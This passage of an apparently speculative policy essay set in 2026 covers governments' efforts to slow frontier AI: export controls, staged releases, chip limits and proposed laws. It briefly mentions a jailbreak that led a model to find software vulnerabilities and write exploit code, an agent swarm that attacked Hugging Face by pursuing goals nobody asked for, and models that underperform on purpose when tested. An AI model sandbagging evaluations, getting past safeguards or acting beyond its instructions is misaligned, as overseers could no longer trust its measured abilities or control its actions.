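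The next day Trump dropped even the vague offer of guardrails. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes a series of posts in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also phoned Huang during a live interview at a technology conference and told the audience that robots would not take over the world. Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had favoured fast AI development from the start, but now saw the AI boom as his own and the safety warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

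David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, responded to Amodei's request for coordination in a 13 September post. He wrote that if unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported the companies' decision to be responsible, "but stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that a company may delay its own models whenever it likes, and antitrust law becomes a problem only when competitors agree on the delay. But Amodei had argued that one company slowing alone would not be enough.

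Other Republicans were less dismissive. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", as long as the country kept its edge over China. He proposed "one big meeting" of the industry's leaders. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, expected officials to discuss next steps that week.

The companies' leaders met Trump on 29 September, when six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". In his November essay, Amodei presented the accord as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The comparison is partly fair because the accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but an auditor who checks whether a company's controls work is less intrusive than a team with staff badges that watches how the company trains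 its models.

In just over two weeks, the administration went from calling the danger a hoax to accepting some outside checks, but it still refused to slow down. It did make a small start on Amodei's third step by agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting incidents.

### What Beijing, Brussels and London said

Parts of the Chinese government take the danger seriously, even though the Foreign Ministry's talk of "fearmongering" suggests that Beijing denies it. Two days after Amodei's essay, the standards committee TC260 published its own warning about self-improving AI, which is close to Amodei's first reason for slowing down.

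China had grounds to reject the proposal even if it shared Amodei's fears. He wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips, so China, which is behind, would have to slow down and also give up much of its chance of catching up. Amodei combines the two demands because he thinks a lead over China is what lets American companies slow down safely. But a Chinese official could easily read his plan as a way to make that lead permanent. If Washington wants an agreement on pace, it may have to make concessions on chips.

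The EU's position is different because it has already legislated. Constantin points out that Amodei's essay never mentions Europe, although much of what Amodei describes has been binding there since August 2025. The binding rules cover testing, risk reduction, security and incident reporting. They only partly cover embedded evaluators, since the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model but does not station anyone inside a company. The AI Act has no counterpart to Amodei's limits on the rate of progress. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, and the Commission threatened a recall the day before Amodei's essay. Her view and the recall threat both concern what happens after something goes wrong.

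An agreement between companies to slow down could be even harder to defend in Europe than in America. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly forbids competitors to agree to "limit or control" technical development. An exception covers agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The companies' lawyers would have to argue that a slowdown promotes technical progress. That argument is not absurd if the alternative is a disaster, but few lawyers would want to rely on it.

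Britain's ministers have come closer to Amodei's idea in their statements. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advises against releasing a system whose risks are inadequately controlled. This resembles Amodei's definition of pacing, but it covers only release, and Narayan can't enforce it. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, wants common international standards before a national law. That matches the companies' view that coordination has to come before restraint, but it doesn't endorse a slowdown.

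### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Trump's main stated reason for refusing was the race with China. He argued that AI will decide which country is the most powerful, and that slowing down would give away America's lead because China would not slow down too. He also argued that winning the race would help America deal with AI's risks.

The force of this argument depends on how long the lead is. Suppose American developers are 8 months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed and do not depend on American work. After 16 months the Americans have made 8 months' worth of progress and the Chinese have made 16, so the lead is gone. By then the Americans have gained 8 months for safety work, the difference between the time that has passed and the progress they have made. Slowing more gently makes the lead last longer but does not buy more time overall.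 At three-quarters speed the lead lasts 32 months, the Americans make 24 months' worth of progress, and the gain is again 8 months:

time gained before the rival catches up = original lead

A country that slows alone without falling behind can therefore gain no more time than the length of its lead. Amodei hoped for a year or two, which would require either a US lead of that length or a slowdown in China as well, so his plan needs chip controls and an international agreement. If chip controls held Chinese developers to three-quarters speed while American developers went at half speed, the same 8-month lead would last 32 months and provide 16 months of extra time.

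The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies advance partly by copying what American companies release, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the United States would gain more time than calculated. If they automated their own research instead, they could speed up, and the United States would gain less. Trump is right that a long slowdown by one country would put that country at a serious disadvantage, but this doesn't count against a short one, or against the tools for a joint slowdown that the July signatories wanted.

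The phrase "whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that the winner keeps control of what it has built. If an American company lost control of a swarm much more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, the swarm's American origin would offer little protection. Altman made a similar point when he wrote that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness, or let capabilities get ahead of alignment and monitoring". Winning could help with safety, as Trump says, because the leading country has the best defensive tools and more influence over any agreement. But it can use its lead for extra safety work only if it is willing to give up some of that lead.

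Competition between companies is similar. Axios describes the laboratories as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by competing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. A government can solve this for its own companies by applying the same rule to all of them. No authority can do that for the United States and China, so each would need a way to verify what the other was doing.

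A dilemma exists only if both sides think racing is dangerous. A president who believes the danger is a hoax sees no benefit in mutual restraint, even if inspectors could verify it, so Trump's doubts about the risk seem to explain more of his refusal than his concern about China does. If he came to share Amodei's fears, the race would be a reason to negotiate with Beijing as well as a reason not to slow down alone.

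### Growth, doubt and the companies' motives

Trump also sees AI as a source of wealth. He told Huang's audience that data centres "make people wealthy, and they make states wealthy", and compared them to oil, as The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'* reports. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, so investors seemed to agree that slowing down would be expensive.

Amodei himself offers a better argument against delay. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a great many people would die because of a year's delay. He replies that progress will "still seem fast" under his plan, and people could keep using existing models, including for medical research. Whether the delay is worth it then depends on how likely a catastrophe is,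 which nobody knows precisely.

Trump's posts made assertions on that question but gave no evidence. His administration has also acted as though the danger were real. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over fears about their hacking ability, and in September Trump took credit for stopping the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Those actions are hard to reconcile with the claim that warnings about dangerous models are a conspiracy.

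The sceptics have a point about Amodei's forecast. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody asked for, and similar incidents at other companies make it unlikely that OpenAI was simply careless. But the attack is much weaker evidence that a swarm could take over the internet within a year. Amodei calls this his "worry", and whether it happens depends on how quickly both attackers and defenders improve. A government could reasonably doubt his timeline and still want the ability to slow down in case he is right.

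Sacks said Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an established company uses rules to keep out newer rivals. He also said developers wanted to slow down partly because they could face enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump was suspicious for nearly the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, because rules that protect the leading companies from competition would not bankrupt them.

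Amodei had already answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, when he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. This is a good answer for a small company that builds on other people's models, but a much weaker one for a young company about to reach the frontier, which would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

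Critics who want more regulation distrust the companies too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement to slow everyone down could benefit the leading company. Karpf objects to entrusting Amodei with so much power and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

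Self-interested people can make sound proposals, so it is better to judge each step by how much it relies on trusting the companies. Embedded evaluators require the least trust, provided they really are free to publish what they find. The antitrust waiver requires the most, because it would let a few very large companies agree on how fast they compete. If a government grants one, it could reduce the danger by setting the limits itself and letting the companies discuss only how to meet them.

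## When has a government stopped or delayed AI work?

The clearest cases come from the United States, even though its president rejects the idea of slowing down. In June 2026, the US government held back new models that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished. Two other actions affect the work that leads to new models and discoveries. The government reportedly asked American companies to pause research on code-breaking, and it controls sales of advanced chips to China.

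Italy had acted three years earlier, on privacy grounds. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority used emergency powers under EU privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it trained on and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. ChatGPT stayed available elsewhere, and OpenAI continued to build models.

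### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the company received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that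 it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

The trigger was Amazon researchers' report of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. The jailbroken Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

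The government has published less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the model's risks. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not review the order beforehand, because the law did not require them to.

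Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defence of acting so fast. If officials thought a jailbreak might open dangerous abilities to foreigners, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. That is a good reason to suspend access for a few days, but a weaker one for nearly three weeks, unless the government found something worse than what the Amazon report described. Anthropic pointed out that nobody can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every new release in the industry.

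The order ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests.

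For two weeks, the order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the company's best model, though it did not forbid any training. The researchers still had the older models, so the loss was probably small. A similar order lasting a year would cause a larger loss at a company whose models write most of its code.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips, which are physically shipped across borders. People who use Fable 5, however, only send questions and get answers over the internet, and never receive the model itself.

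The legal case therefore depends on what counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether giving an answer releases the technology behind it. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

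It would probably point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, slowly and imperfectly, from the version that a computer runs, and the rules on deemed exports still exempt that version. By this comparison, the possibility of copying is not enough for the rules to apply.

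The letter was also weak because the rule it cited was narrower than the order. The rule covers military intelligence users from a group of countries that includes China and Russia, but the department applied the order to foreigners of every nationality except those with lawful US residence. The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, which fits the facts better but still applies only when there is an export.

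Harvard Law Review's argument is persuasive when applied to customers, but much less so for employees who handle the model's weights, since the weights are the technology itself. The government's legal power may therefore be strongest over foreign staff inside a laboratory, where an order could slow development, and weakest over the public, whose misuse it was trying to prevent. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

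### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It had already shown the government the model and its launch plans. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

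OpenAI named no order or statute that required the delay. The worry was again hacking, although OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts the model below the company's critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said it was releasing the model in phases partly because it was uncertain about the model's abilities, so the government may not have caused all of the delay.

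The company complied but objected. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems and from others. It called the preview the quickest way to a general release while the government worked out a repeatable procedure.

### Do these cases amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that the administration's actions amount to licensing, in a long article for the centre and another for the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He accepts that no single step created it, but argues that together the actions let the administration decide, as a licensing authority does, what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it.

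Officials' statements support him. When Fable 5 returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary framework, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework.

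The counterargument starts with the June executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised the order for this, though the center's scholar Kristian Stout warned that the review could still turn into gatekeeping. A licensing system also normally makes every company apply before it releases a product, whereas the Commerce Department acted against one company, after a release, over a specific finding. David Sacks presented the order as a temporary fix and wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026).

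These points fit June's first case fairly well, since it resembles a product recall, but they fit GPT-5.6 badly because OpenAI waited for approval before a general launch. Conner seems right about closed American models that are very good at hacking. There may be more cases than the public knows about. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the National Security Agency's role to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models, so it is unclear whether he means more than the ones from June.

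A real licence would be easier on developers in one respect, because applicants can usually read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process.

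### The request to pause code-breaking research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

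According to VandeHei, the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been telling the government since the summer that their progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption in question, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

Nobody has identified a legal power behind the request, and it is unclear whether every company complied. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models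 from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The NSA has since disputed the reports and said it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*).

Both sides' statements could be true, because a pause on one subject need not slow AI in general. The companies could still train models and use them for everything else. If the reports are accurate, though, the request went further than the June actions in that it concerned what companies do with their own models in private.

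A pause of this kind would give banks and governments more time to change their encryption before anyone could break it, but only while nobody else makes the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third laboratory could too, perhaps in a country where the NSA has no influence. The extra time is therefore useful mainly if the warning to change encryption goes out at once. The NSA issued a public warning that week, sooner than even the companies expected.

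### Chip controls as a brake on China

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, under the same export laws as in the Fable case. The stated aim is to protect national security, mainly by keeping the most advanced computing from China's military. Because training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, the controls also slow civilian developers.

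Nvidia's H100, which China may not freely buy, performs about 989 trillion operations per second in a format commonly used for training. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the 2023 rules, performs about 148 trillion. With 10,000 chips at full theoretical speed, training the model in the earlier example, which requires 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would take six weeks on H100s and 40 weeks on H20s. A Chinese developer could make up the difference with nearly seven times as many chips, if it could get and power them.

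The US government has often changed its rules on exporting AI chips to China. It tightened them in 2023, after Nvidia had adapted its chips to comply with the first version. In April 2025 the Trump administration also required a licence for the H20, then relented that summer. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the H200, a stronger chip, case by case. Among other conditions, an outside laboratory had to test the chips, and Nvidia could send China no more than half the volume it sold to American customers. The administration tightened the controls again in November 2026.

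A broader plan, Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have capped chip exports to most countries, partly to stop chips reaching China through third countries. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it that May, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* discusses possible replacements, from a stricter worldwide licence to measures aimed at places where smuggling is common.

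Enforcement has been uneven too. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that Kessler's bureau had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The bureau was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

The controls have probably had a large effect on China's computing capacity. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. A 2025 survey by Epoch AI, a research group, found about 75% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and American companies would have spent more than Chinese ones even without the controls. Beijing also discouraged its own companies from buying the H20. But the United States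 and its allies also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, which makes it harder for Huawei to fill the gap.

The effect on the models is smaller and harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and they were still only months behind in late 2026. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had sold legally before the controls tightened in 2023. By the rule of thumb in the first section, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model competed with leading American ones.

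A short gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show that chip controls have failed, because without them the gap might have been shorter, or China might have led. The controls also don't stop Chinese developers from learning from published research and the answers of American models. The chip shortage should hurt these developers more in work that can't be copied, such as running thousands of AI agents on a company's own research.

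### Which cases slowed development?

| Case | Power used | What stopped or slowed | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU privacy law | Public use in one country | About four weeks | OpenAI added privacy and age measures |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export controls | Release, and internal use by foreign staff | 19 days for Fable 5 | Anthropic added a safeguard and the government lifted the order |
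| GPT-5.6, 2026 | None; a request | General release | 12 days until approval | The government agreed to a broad launch |
| Cryptography research, 2026 | None known; a reported request | One kind of internal use, if the companies complied | Unknown | Unresolved in early December |
| Chips for China, since 2022 | Export controls | Training and internal use in China | More than four years | Still in force |

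Only the chip controls have clearly slowed development, and the country that imposed them used them against a rival. The Italian order, the staged release of GPT-5.6 and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models delayed access to models that already existed, though the withdrawal also briefly affected foreign staff. The cryptography request may have slowed one line of American research, but none of these actions limited how much computing power an American company could use to train its next model.

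## How could a law limit the pace of AI development?

No major government has passed a law that limits how fast companies may develop AI. American lawmakers, campaigners and researchers have proposed several such limits. Some proposals would restrict the computing power used in a training run or the construction of data centres. Officials can measure both fairly easily, but these limits become less effective as training methods improve. Other proposals would restrict dangerous abilities or research on self-improving AI. These limits target the danger more directly, but they are hard to define and even harder to check.

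### A cap on training compute

A compute cap forbids training runs above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), and it applies without a triggering event. A breach would show up in chip purchases, electricity use and data centre records, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 17 weeks even at full theoretical speed.

The weakness of a cap is that developers keep learning to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor k each year, it falls by k^t over t years. To hold that ability fixed, a cap that starts at C has to fall just as fast:

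cap after t years = C / k^t

With k = 3 and C = 10^26, the cap must drop to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years to keep the best permitted model from improving. If the cap stayed at 10^26, progress would slow but not stop, because the best permitted model would keep improving as though its developer's compute tripled every year.

The usual estimate of k comes from the research group Epoch AI, which in 2024 studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes k about 2.8. The uncertainty range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so k could be from 1.8 to 5.3. The table shows what a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to change to in each case.

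| Years after the cap starts | k = 1.8 | k = 3 | k = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

After five years, the highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest. A regulator who guessed the wrong k would either restrain nobody or ban models that were harmless when the law passed.

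Epoch AI's figure may also be out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR measured overall improvement, not k, but if training efficiency also improved twice as fast, k would be 9 and the three-year cap would be about 1.4 × 10^23.

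The price of using a model is a bad guide to k because it also reflects cheaper chips, competition between sellers, and small models trained on the answers of large ones. Prices have often fallen faster than the training compute needed for a given level of performance, so a regulator who estimated k from prices would lower the cap too quickly.

Enforcement gets harder as the cap falls, because more organisations have enough chips to exceed it. At full speed, 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only about six weeks to reach 3.7 × 10^24, and many more organisations own 1,000 chips than own 10,000. The law would also need to give someone the authority to keep lowering the cap, with at least as much flexibility as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* provides. That Senate bill on testing covers systems above 10^26 operations and lets a cabinet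 secretary propose a new definition by rule.

### A licence before training

Under a licensing law, a developer needs permission to start a large training run. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced such a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, in September. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that a new federal agency would license both training and deployment, and that independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Khanna based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR.

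The records that would reveal a breach of a cap would also reveal an unlicensed training run, though auditors might hear about it first. A licence requirement slows development only if the agency refuses applications or takes a long time to decide on them. If the agency approves every application within a week, the requirement works as a safety standard and adds some paperwork. If it has too few staff to process applications, the requirement acts as a moratorium, even though legislators didn't vote for one.

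The agency would also have to decide before there was a model to test. It could examine the developer's security, its plans for stopping the run and the behaviour of its previous model. That evidence is useful, but the agency could learn little from it about abilities that first appear in the new model. Licensing training therefore works best with a second approval before release, which Khanna's bill includes.

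### A pause triggered by a measured ability

A law could instead let development continue until a model passes a test, for example by completing a set of AI research projects without help. The developer would then have to stop using the model internally, or stop training its successor, until it met conditions set in advance. Several companies have voluntarily made similar promises, though some have since weakened them.

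Evaluators would detect a breach through tests, so the law has to specify who runs them and how often. If an ability doubles every four months and evaluators test every two, a model could be about 40% past the trigger before anyone noticed. To catch the model before it passed the level that worries people, the law would have to set the trigger at roughly 70% of that level, and lower still if evaluators needed weeks to agree on a result.

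A larger problem is that a test can miss an ability. Some models perform worse on purpose when they detect a test, and evaluators may not give a model the tools it needs to perform at its best. A developer that controls the testing also has a reason not to test thoroughly. All of these failures make development more likely to continue, so an ability trigger needs outside testers and a backup limit on compute.

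### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. After the November election, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and suggested a "skinny bill" covering only that, which he thought might attract Republican support. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill.

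The September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill would instead ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six traits it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and the ban would cover use inside a company.

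Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill's sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, which supports the objection. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a prosecutor could easily describe that as greatly accelerating research. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs, but a ban on possession could remove some of the models most likely to help with them. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, so an engineer could be punished for failing to notice what a model could do.

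Khanna's bill takes a better approach by restricting an activity. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and the agency approves. A hospital could keep using a model that is good at AI research, as long as nobody used it to develop its successor.

An activity is harder to detect than an ability, though, because testers can measure what a model can do in their own laboratory but need access to a company to learn what it does with the model. The law would also have to distinguish self-improvement from ordinary work, since engineers have used software to improve other software for decades. One possible rule would require a person to approve each new training run and each change to the training method, but if a company ran thousands of experiments a day, that person would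 soon approve them without reading them.

### A ban on superintelligence

The Sanders and Casar bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives two definitions from the text: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition, since the one in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the proposal from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, includes systems that merely "match" people across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

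Both definitions leave a lot for the tester to decide. Models are far better at some tasks than others, so the result depends on which tasks the tester counts and whether the tester compares the model with an average person or an expert. The second definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. The list of precursor traits is partly meant to address this problem by stopping development earlier. Without the list, a ban could take effect only after somebody had built the banned system. The sponsors' summary says the new agency would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which assumes that the system would not prevent its own destruction.

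People who violate the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorse the bill. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

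The bill would also impose a temporary pause on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter, and would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before deploying it. The pause is the clearest pacing commitment in any of the American bills, because it names a threshold, a starting date and an authority, but the conditions for ending it are vaguer. An administration that opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving a few posts unfilled, while one that favoured AI could staff the department with people who wrote permissive rules.

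### A moratorium on data centres

Sen. Bernie Sanders had proposed a different limit in March. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres and upgrades to existing ones until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), relies partly on the 2023 call for a six-month pause and on a later statement by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others against building superintelligence.

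A moratorium on data centre construction is the easiest of these limits to enforce, because a large data centre needs building permits and a grid connection, and it shows up in satellite images. However, existing data centres would keep running. A company that uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run could make the next run up to ten times bigger without building anything, if it was willing to take chips away from customers and other research. Training methods would also keep improving. The moratorium would therefore affect businesses that want more capacity for ordinary AI services much sooner than it would affect frontier models.

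The condition for ending the moratorium is also weak. Congress has struggled for years to pass an AI law, so the moratorium could last far longer than its supporters expect. It could also end early if Congress passed a law that met the bill's wording but did little about frontier models.

### A court order

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In their complaint, the nonprofits quote the companies' acknowledgements that AI could do catastrophic harm and accuse them of following an "unlawful path to disaster".

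Nonprofits seeking to freeze frontier AI development are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general is also using against OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. No statute forbids either, so the plaintiffs must show that these practices break some other law or persuade the judge that they are unfair.

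The nonprofits have a harder case than the attorney general, who is suing over an attack that happened. Under the same law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue. It helps the nonprofits that California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff and resources to respond to the practice. But California judges can refuse to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy, and whether the country should stop building frontier AI is a very large one.

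If the plaintiffs won, the judge could hold a company that disobeyed the order in contempt. The order would bind only the companies in the suit, so their competitors could carry on. The judge would also have to define a "new" model precisely enough for engineers to know when they had trained one. Even if the plaintiffs eventually lost, a suit that survived the first attempts to dismiss it would let them demand internal documents and question executives under oath. They might learn more about the companies' research than any regulator currently knows.

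The suit also shows that views have hardened. In September the Alliance for Secure AI, another of the plaintiffs, declined to endorse Sanders's ban because it preferred "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later it asked a court for something almost as sweeping.

### How would anyone check?

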